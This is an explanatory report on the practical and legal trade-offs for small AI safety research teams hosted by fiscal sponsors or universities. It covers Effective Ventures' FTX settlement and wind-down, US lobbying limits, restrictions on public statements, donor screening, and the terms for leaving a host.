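Closing EV has taken longer than the one to two years it expected. By early 2026 CEA, which had absorbed EA Funds, was the only project left. Robinson, who now runs CEA, and his chief of staff wrote in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) that CEA planned to leave EV in early to mid-2026. EV UK had not filed to dissolve by May, according to Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)*. In July it was still on the charity register with three trustees, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation*. As of late 2026, EV is thus taking no new projects and slowly winding down.

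### BERI's smaller exposure

BERI, a charity that supports university research groups, also returned its FTX money through a settlement with the estate. It publicised the outcome because many other recipients might face similar demands. BERI had received $100,000 from the FTX Foundation's Future Fund by July 2022, less than half a per cent of what EV repaid.

BERI could bear a claim of that size more easily. At the end of 2024 it had about $900,000 in net assets without donor restrictions, and it had probably never depended on FTX. Its failure would also have done less harm. The groups it supports would have lost a convenient way to buy laptops and hire contractors, but their academics would have kept their university jobs, whereas an EV project's staff had no other employer.

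### Two sponsors that closed

Open Collective Foundation, an American charity that hosted more than 600 groups through an online platform, announced in February 2024 that it would dissolve by the end of the year. It said it could not sustain its range of complex services while also paying for the platform. It stopped accepting donations in mid-March and gave groups until the end of September, about seven months after the announcement, to spend their money or move it to another charity. Groups with employees had to act sooner. Many small sponsors also fail to recover their costs, so other good projects could lose their host in the same way.

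The San Francisco Parks Alliance, which raised money for the city's parks and sponsored about 80 community groups, did much more damage. In spring 2025 it emerged that the charity had spent at least $3.8 million of restricted money on its own running costs. It closed that June, leaving groups unable to access money they had raised, and city officials began investigating. A project can have a legal right to restricted money and still recover little of it if the host has spent it and cannot repay it.

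The EV case took up hosted projects' time, caused them stress and reduced their independence, but they kept operating, and several now receive large grants of their own. Open Collective Foundation's groups had to move quickly. Only the Parks Alliance groups appear to have lost donated money on a large scale, and they lost it because the host misused it, not because another project was sued. A small team may be more likely to be harmed by a host that quietly spends its funds than by a lawsuit against another project under the same host. Three cases are too few to establish how likely either is.

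### Badly run or badly designed?

Despite EV's experience, Robinson thinks that EV-like services are still in demand and that somebody could run a good sponsor for projects in this community, although it would be difficult. He would rather somebody start a new sponsor than repair EV, because of EV's reputation and its awkward arrangement of two boards and two chief executives. He led EV through the crisis and then moved to its largest project, so he had reasons to defend both the institution and the decision to leave it, though he also lists many of EV's failures in detail.

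Much of the record supports him. A finance team hired two years earlier could have stopped projects from spending pledges, and a chief executive could have made decisions in days that took the boards weeks. Clear conflict-of-interest rules would have removed the confusion over Beckstead's and MacAskill's roles, and good staff lawyers would have cost less than outside lawyers in an emergency. The host could have made all of these changes without separating its projects.

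Better management would not have prevented the claim. Robinson doubts that even EV's later, stricter checks on donors would have uncovered the fraud at FTX, which had also deceived professional investors. Any host that accepted the same gifts in 2022 would have faced the same demand as a single defendant. The estate noted in its filing that suing many smaller recipients would cost more than it recovered. A separately incorporated project with a $750,000 grant might therefore have obtained better terms than EV US, which had $22.5 million worth pursuing. Longview and CEA, with much larger grants, would probably have had to pay either way.

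Subsidiaries could keep some of the advantages of a shared host while limiting shared liability. A commenter on *EV updates* objected that subsidiaries independent enough to satisfy a court would defeat most of the purpose of centralising. The objection is strong if the sponsor wants to manage the projects closely, but weaker if the main benefit is a shared accountant and payroll system, which separate subsidiaries could still use.

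EV's mistakes made the crisis worse, but its structure is the reason projects with no FTX money were caught up in it. A well-run sponsor with modest projects, varied donors and decent insurance can reduce that risk to a level many small teams should accept. Sharing a host becomes harder to justify as its projects grow and their risks diverge. EV had reached that point well before November 2022, but the three researchers' sponsor may be far from it.

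### Terms and checks that lower the risk

A team can find out a good deal before it signs, mostly from the host's accounts and insurance documents, and can ask for several protections in the agreement:

- **Reserves.** Compare the host's cash with its restricted funds, then look at what it has beyond them. At the end of 2024 Ashgro had roughly $300,000 in net assets without donor restrictions to support 18 projects. If restricted funds exceed cash by a wide margin, ask who owes the host the difference and when they will pay.
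- **Pledges.** The agreement should bar every project from spending money that has not arrived, unless the host has set aside reserves to cover it.
- **Charges.** The project's fund should pay the agreed fee and the costs of the project's own mistakes, but not another project's settlement or legal bills. An indemnity, a promise to cover the host's losses, should be limited in the same way.
- **Insurance.** Ask for the certificate. Ten projects may share a single limit, and lawyers' fees may count towards it.
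- **Neighbours.** Ask what the other projects do, and whether one donor supplies most of their money. Ask too whether any board member works for that donor. EV UK's 2025 accounts disclose that one of its three trustees was an employee of Open Philanthropy, its largest funder.
- **Warning.** The host should tell projects promptly about a large claim, a regulator's inquiry or a missed payroll, and let them start moving to another charity at once. A 60-day notice period is little use if the host's accounts are already frozen.

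The donor can also ask the host, in a letter, to hold the gift on trust for the stated research and to pass any balance to another charity with similar purposes if the host closes. A lawyer should check the wording, because the host must keep real discretion over the money while holding it.

None of these terms can recover money the host has already spent, which is the strongest reason to leave less of it there. If the donor paid the three researchers' $100,000 in four quarterly instalments, the host would rarely hold much more than $25,000 of it. But the researchers would have to trust the donor to keep paying, and the host might refuse to sign year-long employment contracts after receiving only one quarter's money.

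## How the host's rules and reputation constrain a project

Even a solvent, well-run host can stop the three researchers from doing things they could do alone. Charity law limits a charity's political activity, including that of every project that is legally part of it. The host also sets its own rules, for instance about public statements or which donors it will accept. Funders, journalists and officials may also judge a project by the organisation behind it. The researchers can negotiate over the host's own rules before they join, but they can't negotiate over the law or the host's reputation.

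### One lobbying allowance for every project

US public charities may lobby, up to a limit. For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, which excludes most research and public education. Under comprehensive sponsorship (Model A), a project's lobbying is legally the sponsor's and counts toward the sponsor's limit, according to *Fiscal Sponsors and Advocacy* (2025), a guide from Alliance for Justice, which advises charities on advocacy.

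By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says this usually means under 5%. Most public charities can replace this vague test with a fixed spending limit by filing a short form, and volunteers' unpaid time then doesn't count. The limit depends on how much the charity spends on its exempt purposes in a year, and the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale.

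| Yearly spending on exempt purposes | Lobbying limit |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of spending above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of spending above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of spending above $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

At most a quarter of the limit can go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators.

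Suppose a sponsor has chosen the fixed limit and spends $4 million a year on 16 projects of $250,000 each. Its limit is

$225,000 + 5% × ($4,000,000 − $1,500,000) = $350,000.

An equal split would give each project about $21,900. As 16 separate charities, they could each spend 20% of $250,000, or $50,000, for a total of $800,000. Sharing a host cuts their combined allowance by more than half, because the percentage falls as a charity grows.

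If the other 15 projects do only technical research, the sponsor could still let a single policy team spend far more than $50,000 on lobbying. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Little used tax form clears way for nonprofits advocacy* describes this advantage. A sponsor with several policy teams would have to ration its lobbying allowance. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a post that urges donors to fund lobbying, reports that the largest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with more than $100 million from the AI industry. That group alone would have used nearly all of this sponsor's allowance.

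A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its exemption if its lobbying over four years exceeds the combined limits by more than half. In an example from the tax regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, a charity with combined limits of $355,000 spent $420,000. It would owe $16,250 for the three years in which it went over, but it would keep its exemption because its total was 18% too high. One team's overspending in a single month is therefore unlikely to end the exempt status of a sponsor's other projects, but the team and the sponsor would need to agree on who pays the tax.

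Under pre-approved grant sponsorship (Model C), the project is a separate organisation and does its own lobbying, but the sponsor must still count any grant it makes for lobbying as its own lobbying spending.

The researchers' study of how models behave under testing would not count as lobbying. If they urged a senator's staff to support a bill requiring such tests, the cost of their time would count. Comments on a regulator's draft rule would not count, because a regulation is not legislation. Ashgro tells applicants that it can support non-partisan policy research but has limited room for work such as a paper in favour of a proposed AI safety law. Some papers of that kind don't count towards the limit, if they set out the facts fully and fairly and don't urge readers to contact legislators, but a sponsor may not want to rely on this exception. Alliance for Justice's *Rules of the Game*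 lists excessive caution among sponsors as a common problem and attributes some of it to funders' restrictions. Private foundations, for instance, cannot earmark grants for lobbying, so a project may have no money it can use for lobbying even when its sponsor's limit would allow it.

No 501(c)(3) organisation may support or oppose candidates to any degree, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) confirms. A project may explain why an AI bill failed, but it may not tell readers to vote against the senator who blocked it. If a Model A project told readers this on its website, the sponsor would have broken the law and could lose its tax exemption. Staff can campaign in their own time, as private citizens.

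English charities may campaign for a change in the law if doing so serves their purposes, but politics cannot become their reason for existing. They may not support a party or candidate.

### Two groups that wanted to lobby

PauseAI US campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, by its founder Holly Elmore, describes setting up two organisations. One is a charity that has chosen the fixed lobbying limit. The other is an "action fund", a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that can lobby without limit but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. Manifund sponsored the group for a 5% fee until the IRS granted the charity its own status.

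On its fundraising page, PauseAI US also gave lobbying as a main reason for being legally separate from PauseAI Global, the international group, since it has to follow US lobbying law closely. It planned to spend about $300,000 a year, which would allow about $60,000 of lobbying. Salaries for its three staff came to $260,000. If its Washington organiser earned a third of that and only lobbied, his pay alone would exceed the limit, so a second organisation would be useful.

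The Center for AI Policy, which pressed Congress for strong AI safety laws, was a 501(c)(4) and thought only about 40% of its work would suit a charity. When it ran short of money in 2025, it appealed to the public, partly through Manifund. Manifund was willing to commit $50,000 but was unsure whether it could pass on the full $400,000 the group wanted, because a charity can give only limited sums to a 501(c)(4). The group has since closed, as *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* reports.

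The group's legal form narrowed the list of possible donors, but probably doesn't explain the closure by itself. The group said one funder had heard from third parties that funding the group was not a good use of money. A commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* pointed out that most AI safety charities that do advocacy are also short of money, and blamed the large funders' dislike of advocacy more than the tax rules.

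A hosted project that wants to lobby more than its sponsor allows can copy PauseAI US on a smaller scale by keeping its research with the sponsor and lobbying through a new or existing 501(c)(4). The sponsor and the 501(c)(4) need separate accounts, and the sponsor's money must not pay for the 501(c)(4)'s unrestricted lobbying.

### Effective Ventures and public comment

A host can restrict what its projects' staff say in public. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Effective Ventures (EV) required staff and board members at all its projects to get central approval for any public communication about FTX, including forum posts and podcast interviews. It relaxed the rule slightly in late December. From February 2023, staff needed approval only to discuss EV's relationship with FTX or EV's legal structure. By autumn 2024, the rule covered little more than EV's structure and the details and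 legal implications of the settlement.

EV's lawyers had repeatedly advised that public statements carried serious legal risk. *The relative silence on FTX/SBF*, by a litigator who had recently left a large law firm, explains the reasoning behind such advice. Lawyers in a big bankruptcy read almost everything that anyone connected with it has written. Honest people misremember or confuse what they knew at the time with what they later read in the press, and an opposing lawyer can make these mistakes look like lies. A public account can also draw innocent colleagues into the case and create false leads, which cost creditors money because the bankruptcy estate pays for the time spent on them.

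Oliver Habryka replied that he guessed fewer than one in ten of the leaders who spoke out would face substantial legal proceedings, and that those who did would each spend perhaps $10,000 and 25 hours on them. Speaking out would then take an average of about $1,000 and two and a half hours per leader, which he thought most would gladly spend. He also expected more information to help the courts and the creditors.

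His figures may be fair for an individual, but they leave out the cost to the host. The law treats what an organisation's people know as known to the organisation, so a trustee's blog post could become evidence against EV. If a post had added 1% to EV's $26.8 million settlement, it would have cost about $268,000. But the settlement covered everything EV had received in 2022, so staying silent did not get EV a discount on that money. Silence may have prevented other claims, but nobody can now check.

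Robinson later judged that the policy had badly damaged the effective altruism community's ability to understand what had happened, but he remained unsure whether adopting it had been a mistake. When EV pressed its outside lawyers for their reasons, it often found their advice too broad, but few people had time to do this. The advice was also hard to apply across two countries, because British law protects fewer communications with lawyers and Americans sue more readily. EV feared facing both problems at once. Some staff kept quiet even after EV relaxed the rules, because they were confused or scared.

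The policy affected Will MacAskill, then a trustee, who tried several times to publish his reflections. EV's lawyers strongly advised against allowing it. Elizabeth (2023), in *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing*, gives two more examples. EV's board had made a cautious general rule and lacked the time to consider exceptions, so it ordered Giving What We Can to stop its annual drive for new pledges. A leader at another project wanted to comment informally on a controversial issue, and someone at EV refused. When Elizabeth checked this story, the leader was no longer sure the comments should have appeared and felt unable to tell the story publicly without consulting colleagues.

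One person who replied to Elizabeth defended EV on that ground, arguing that a second opinion may have been useful if the comments were angry, and that publishing MacAskill's account during an investigation might have influenced witnesses. Ozzie Gooen, whose research group QURI had joined Rethink Priorities, said he had seen nothing similar there. Elizabeth answered that EV had also approved things freely until the crisis, so a quiet period at another host is weak evidence of how it would act in one.

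A team choosing a host cannot rely on the host's everyday practice. The researchers could ask for a clause that lets them publish research findings without approval and limits any emergency restriction to the subject of the dispute and a fixed period. The sponsor would probably insist on keeping the power to stop a statement that could expose it to a serious claim.

### Refusing a donor

EV also became stricter about whose money it would take. It began checking the background of everyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000 to EV or any of its projects. For these checks, EV used a commercial database that relies mainly on court cases and published reports of misconduct, and it also considered judgements about a person's character. It kept a list of people whose donations it would refuse. At least one project decided not to approach a donor because of the new process.

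EV kept the list centrally, and not everyone who raised money for its projects knew all the names on it. A project could therefore have spent months seeking money from a donor whom EV would turn away, though Robinson knew of no case where this had happened.

The researchers' donor would be giving $100,000, which is above EV's threshold. A refusal would hurt these three researchers more than it would a large project, because they have only one donor. Before they sign, they should give a prospective host the donor's name and ask whether it would accept the gift. Screening also protects them from claims over other projects' donors.

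### University rules

A university writes its rules for thousands of staff, so a team that joins one of its labs can rarely change them. The details vary, but four kinds of rule matter for AI safety work.

**Lobbying.** A professor may write to her senator as a private citizen and mention her university position to identify herself. If she wants to lobby as part of her job, an American university will usually expect her to go through its government relations office. She cannot charge the time to a federal grant. Private universities are subject to the same tax-law limits on lobbying as other charities, and state universities are often subject to state rules as well.

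**Industry contracts.** An AI company might offer the three researchers early access to an unreleased model if it can veto what they publish. Major research universities generally refuse such a veto, though they commonly give a company one to three months to check a draft for confidential information. Many US export controls also don't apply to research that the university intends to publish openly. A fiscal sponsor may be willing to sign the company's terms, which would let the researchers test the model but might prevent them from reporting what they found.

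American universities must report gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year from a single foreign source to the Department of Education. AI safety has several wealthy foreign donors, so a university may have to disclose a gift to its centre that the donor would prefer to keep private.

**Statements.** Many American universities now have a policy of institutional neutrality, which means they take no position on public controversies beyond their own work. Some extend this policy to departments and centres. At those universities, a professor could sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but her centre could not endorse it.

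Academic freedom lets professors speak more openly than a fiscal sponsor's staff can. EV made its staff clear every comment about a failed donor, and a university would struggle to require that of its professors. Researchers on short contracts, like those at FHI, have less protection in practice.

### Political pressure on hosts

A government can also pressure a host for reasons unrelated to a particular project. In March 2025, the US government cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts at Columbia University, citing its handling of antisemitism. The next month it froze more than $2 billion in funding at Harvard. Laboratories lost money over disputes they had no part in. In September, a federal judge ruled that the Harvard cuts were unlawful.

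Neither dispute was about AI safety, and the cuts applied to federal money. But the government also tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students, which a court blocked. If it had succeeded, any lab with foreign doctoral students would have suffered, no matter who funded its research.

In 2026, pressure on fiscal sponsors has come mainly through Congress. The Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act would make sponsors report how much money each project received, what the project did, when the arrangement began and who managed it for the sponsor (Nonprofit Law Blog, *HR 9721*, 2026). The bill's supporters concede that most sponsorship is legitimate (House Ways and Means Committee, *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026*, 2026). The committee approved the bill 23 to 15 in late July (Office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker, *Smucker Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act Advances Through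 Ways and Means Committee*, 2026). The legislation would also impose new excise taxes on improper conduit arrangements, and the committee advanced another bill that would require charities to report foreign contributions each year (EY, 2026).

The reporting duty might help AI safety projects, because foundation officers could see what each one received. It would also take up the sponsor's staff time, which could raise its fee.

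In February, Senators Ted Cruz and Ted Budd introduced the U.S. Senate's *SPONSOR Act* (2026), which would make charities liable for how the projects they sponsor use money. The House version covers support for designated terrorist groups, the use of force or threats to interfere with constitutional rights, and the blocking of commerce, according to Congress.wiki's *SPONSOR Act* (2026). Sponsors could defend themselves by showing that they had checked and supervised the project. The bill poses little risk to a three-person team testing language models, but sponsors might be more reluctant to take on a group that protests outside AI companies' offices, as PauseAI US does, because they would have to consider what happens if a demonstration blocks an entrance.

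Sponsors must also consider the risk of losing their tax exemption. In September 2026 the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published a letter objecting to a plan, reported in a newspaper, for Treasury officials to review and perhaps revoke the tax exemptions of left-leaning organisations. The groups named in the letter include the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, neither of which is an AI safety organisation. An AI safety team would be at risk mainly if it shared a sponsor with a politically active project.

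### What the host's name does

The evidence on reputation is mostly insiders' testimony. The Center for AI Policy invited speakers with prestigious credentials to its panels for congressional staff and used the events to meet offices it did not yet know. It also thought that a single university's AI safety group could seem naive to Congress, and that 20 such groups together would be harder to dismiss. On that view, a university's name helps persuade officials to listen to a team, but elected officials also want to know how many voters agree with it. The center described these methods in its own fundraising appeal, so its account is a plausible guess, though one informed by more than 400 meetings in Congress.

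A shared name can also deter a project. A commenter on *CEA Disambiguation* guessed that EV had chosen a neutral name because some of its projects found a public link with effective altruism too damaging. The new name could not separate the projects legally. As Elizabeth argued, outsiders are right to be suspicious when projects in one legal entity claim to be independent, so bad publicity about one of them, such as that over the purchase of Wytham Abbey, can hurt the rest. Other organisations kept asking to join EV during the crisis, so its reputation survived to some extent.

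Funders also worry about their own reputations. Elmore says that Coefficient Giving would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons", though this is the applicant's account of the refusal. *Stop donating to AI safety research* also describes Coefficient as cautious about politically charged advocacy, although Coefficient gave $3 million in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan lobbying group. A host whose projects depend on such a funder has a reason to turn away a campaigning group, even when the law would allow the campaign.

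Gooen argued for sharing a name by comparing hosts to large companies, whose divisions usually gain more from a good brand than they lose in flexibility. The comparison fits a university better than a small sponsor such as Ashgro, whose name will rarely help the three researchers with a journalist. If Ashgro had a scandal, it would be the first thing many people heard about the sponsor.

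## Leaving a host

A project can leave its host if its leaders dislike the host's rules or worry about the host's debts. Under comprehensive sponsorship (Model A), however, the project owns nothing, so the sponsor has to transfer everything the project takes with it.

### What has to move

Suppose the three researchers decide to leave their Model A sponsor halfway through the year. They have $45,000 unspent, and a second donor has pledged another $50,000.

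| What must move | Who holds it | How it moves |
|---|---|---|
| The unspent $45,000 | The sponsor, as a restricted fund | The sponsor grants it to another charity for the same study |
| The pledged $50,000 | The second donor, who promised it to the sponsor | The donor agrees to pay the new host instead |
| Staff contracts | The sponsor | Staff resign and sign with the new employer; in Britain, contracts often transfer automatically with the work |
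| The foreign researcher's visa | The sponsor, as the employer that petitioned for it | The new employer files its own petition |
| Name, website, code and data | The sponsor | The sponsor signs them over in writing |
| Donor list | The sponsor | The sponsor gives the new host a copy, as far as privacy law allows |

Unless the agreement says otherwise, the sponsor may lawfully keep the money, the name and the code, hire three other people and finish the study itself. It can also deduct its fee and any unpaid bills, and it needs to keep the financial records. But it cannot spend the $45,000 on a different purpose or stop the researchers from resigning.

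If the sponsor does release the money, it will normally send it only to another charity. Donors gave the money for charitable purposes, and some took a tax deduction for it, so a sponsor that simply handed it to the researchers or their company could lose its exemption for giving charitable assets to private individuals. A second charity must use the money for charitable purposes anyway, so the sponsor's involvement can end once it makes the grant. The sponsor could instead pay the researchers' company to finish the study, as in pre-approved grant sponsorship (Model C), but it would then have to keep approving budgets and reading reports, so the project would not really have left.

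The new charity has to exist before it can receive the grant. The Social Impact Commons template has a 60-day notice period, but the IRS was taking up to 191 days to decide most full applications. The researchers should therefore find another sponsor, or get their own charity approved, before they give notice.

The 2025 accounts of Effective Ventures (EV) show transfers of this kind. In the year to June 2025, its British charity, EV UK, made grants to two former EV projects: £4.9 million to Giving What We Can UK and £305,889 to Non-Trivial, which runs a fellowship for teenagers. Most of the first grant was probably donations that Giving What We Can had collected for other charities. At the end of June, EV UK still held about £1.27 million for three projects that had left in the previous four months, most of it for 80,000 Hours, the careers charity. The accounts do not explain the delay, but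 EV UK may have been holding money back for final bills.

A researcher on an H-1B visa has the most to lose from leaving a host carelessly, because she cannot start a new job until the new employer has filed its petition. If she is leaving a university that is exempt from the annual H-1B cap, a new employer without that exemption would usually have to enter her in the lottery.

A team leaving a university rarely has a contractual right to take anything with it. A principal investigator can usually move a research grant to another university if both universities and the funder agree. A gift is harder to move, because the donor gave it to the university outright. The university may also own the team's code, so the team should get a written licence to keep using it.

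### Five projects that left or tried to

| Project | Host | When it left | Legal form afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Oxford | 2021 | Project of EV |
| GovAI | EV | 15 November 2024 | US 501(c)(3) charity with a British subsidiary |
| 80,000 Hours | EV | 31 March 2025 | British nonprofit company and a separate registered charity |
| Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) | EV | Still there in early 2026 | Project of EV |
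| Epoch | Rethink Priorities | 2024 or 2025 | US 501(c)(3) charity |
| Apollo Research | Rethink Priorities | Announced in January 2026 | Public benefit corporation |

GovAI left Oxford because its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to GovAI's announcement, the university said that he could not hold both positions and that the centre's affiliation depended on his. The announcement also says that GovAI had already considered becoming a nonprofit to cut its administrative overhead, and that most of its members worked outside Oxford. GovAI wrote the announcement while several researchers still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation, so it had reason to be tactful about the faculty's hiring freeze.

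When GovAI left Oxford, it moved to EV under an arrangement that its *Conflict of Interest* page called temporary. The arrangement lasted about three years. During that time, EV's trustees had authority over GovAI. GovAI's own advisory board made recommendations, which GovAI followed but was not bound by. GovAI is now a US charity with a British subsidiary, according to its *Team* page, and has its own board of directors.

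80,000 Hours announced in December 2023 that it would leave its host, EV, a month after EV's trustees decided to close EV. It left fifteen months later and announced in May 2025 that the process was complete. It set up two organisations, each with its own board. A nonprofit company runs the website, podcast and advice service, while a registered charity takes donations and owns the intellectual property. 80,000 Hours said that independence would give it more control over its systems and staff benefits, and that it did not expect its programmes to change.

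CEA has taken much longer. In January 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* estimated that the move would take 12 to 24 months, because CEA had to create legal entities, hire staff and deal with visas and intellectual property. In April 2025, the leaders of CEA and EA Funds, another EV project, announced that the two would leave together on 1 July. They planned to stop processing new grants for two months around the move, so anyone who applied after 9 May could not expect a decision to be processed before August. The two projects merged on 1 July but stayed inside EV.

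When Robinson and his chief of staff reported the delay in early 2026, a reader asked why CEA should leave EV when it was the last project there. They answered that EV's structure needs a chief executive in each country, while CEA's new structure would need only one in total.

Leaving was also expensive for CEA. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $460,000 to EV's British charity in May 2024 and $990,000 to its American one for the costs of the move. The total of $1.45 million is nearly 7% of CEA's operating spending in 2025, about what a typical sponsor would charge for a year. A project without such a funder would have to pay for its exit itself.

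Epoch, which studies trends in AI, launched in 2022 with Rethink Priorities as its sponsor. Rethink Priorities still counted it among its projects in 2024, but now lists it as a former one. Epoch is now independent but still relies on its main funder, Coefficient Giving, which granted it $22.7 million in October 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, left its host to become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. A charity cannot simply give its property to a company, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted and bought it from the nonprofit at that price (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo also plans to reserve two of its six board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are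 allowed to put its mission first. The first of these directors is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster.

These are established organisations with large funders, and a team of three would have fewer visas, contracts and legal entities to deal with. The best comparison may be Sentient Futures, which began as a programme of Hive, an animal advocacy group. It left after about a year and a half as its focus became more distinct. Its account, *What we learned spinning out a project*, says that little practical guidance was available.

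### Many small organisations or a few large ones?

Ozzie Gooen argued in *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA* (2023) that the effective altruism community had too many small organisations. He found it odd that a few similar funders supplied most of the money but spread it so widely.

Each small organisation repeats the same administrative work. Gooen spent months choosing accountants and setting up payments for QURI, his own research group, before it joined Rethink Priorities. An employee of a small organisation who wants to try another team must usually resign and apply for a new job, which can take two to six months or longer, whereas a manager in a large organisation could lend someone to an urgent project for a few weeks. A large organisation can also end a failed project quickly and give its staff other work, but a small charity may spend months applying to one funder after another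 while its staff gradually leave.

Gooen also distrusts boards because their members usually treat the role as a side project, nobody supervises them, and they were often chosen by the people they are supposed to oversee. A collection of small charities relies on many such boards instead of full-time managers.

At EV, the collapse of one donor disrupted every project. Gooen argued that EV's size could not be the problem, because EV had perhaps 100 employees while the Gates Foundation had about 1,600. This is a good answer to the claim that EV had too many staff, but the Gates Foundation can set one policy for all its staff, and EV's projects were too different for that.

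In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), Zachary Robinson, who ran EV's American charity, put more weight on separating risks and giving each project its own board. He thought, for example, that GovAI and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had very little to gain from sharing a legal entity. But he accepted that running their own operations would be a burden for projects, especially the smaller ones.

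Evidence since then suggests that the burden is real. During 2025, CEA's operations team grew from 5 people to 16, or about a quarter of its staff. Nine people moved to CEA from EV's operations team that year. At EV UK, support staff made up about 15% of employees in the year to June 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since CEA's team includes recruiters and office managers, and EV's projects had some operations staff of their own. GovAI's team page lists about 60 people, roughly a third of whom work in operations, hiring, legal or executive support. Some of this staffing reflects growth, but a shared host could have spread part of the cost.

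Directors are also hard to find. After a long search, EV could not find anyone suitable to replace Robinson as head of its American charity, so he kept the post while running CEA. He blamed the stress, public criticism and lack of job security in such roles. The new boards at 80,000 Hours have eight seats and seven members, four of whom worked for EV, CEA, Longview or Open Philanthropy. Separate entities keep the legal risks apart, but directors from the same few organisations may share the same blind spots.

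One commenter on Gooen's essay thought he had overlooked how much harder founders work for an organisation that feels like their own. Gooen agreed that he would be less motivated inside a mediocre host, but thought that a host with good resources and enough freedom could work well. He had started QURI's work at the Future of Humanity Institute and liked much about it, but left largely because Oxford was a poor fit for programming projects. His experience suggests that a founder's sense of ownership depends more on how much the host interferes than on who legally owns the organisation.

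The two sides partly agree. Gooen accepts that a project should be separate if it creates a serious legal or reputational risk, if its donors dislike the host, or if its job is to judge other organisations. Several EV projects fitted that description. Robinson still wanted somebody to build a good fiscal sponsor. While EV was breaking up, CEA and EA Funds chose to merge, partly because they thought that running a grant-making charity across several countries was "devilishly difficult". They admitted that the merger might make it harder for projects that compete with CEA to get money from EA Funds.

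A possible compromise is to move projects into a subsidiary of the host. In a discussion of *More Centralisation*, one person suggested that Rethink Priorities could do this if its sponsored projects grew or became riskier, and someone replied that the organization was considering it.

A three-person team studying language models is too small to pay for its own administration. It would do better to share a host with other projects and make sure it can leave.

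### Exit terms to agree before joining

The agreement should set a different notice period for each side. Sixty days is enough notice from researchers who are moving to another sponsor. If the sponsor ends the arrangement, the researchers may need to found a charity, so they could ask for six months or more. Open Collective Foundation gave its groups seven months when it closed. The sponsor will still need the right to act at once if the project breaks the law or misuses money.

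The agreement should commit the sponsor to granting the remaining money, by a set date, to a charity that the researchers propose. The sponsor might pay most of it within 30 days of the end of the notice period, hold back only enough for known bills, and pay the rest within another 60 days. It should charge no exit fee beyond its actual costs. To preserve its discretion and control, the sponsor must keep the right to reject a charity that could not run the study properly, but the agreement could require it to give reasons and consider a second choice.

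Moving a pledged grant to a new host requires the donor's help. The researchers can ask each donor to state in the grant letter that later payments may go to a new host if the team moves. This wording is also useful at a university, where the researchers may have no other exit terms.

The sponsor should agree to transfer the project's name, web addresses, code, data and a copy of the donor list to the new charity without charge. If the researchers might later form a company, the agreement should provide for an independent valuation, as in Apollo's case. With the sponsor's consent, the researchers can also publish their code under an open-source licence before they leave, so that they and anyone else can keep using the published version, whoever owns the copyright.

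The agreement should name a second charity to take over the project if the host closes, and require the host to tell its projects as soon as its board votes to close. The researchers should ask the second charity in advance whether it would accept them, and check every year or so that it still would.
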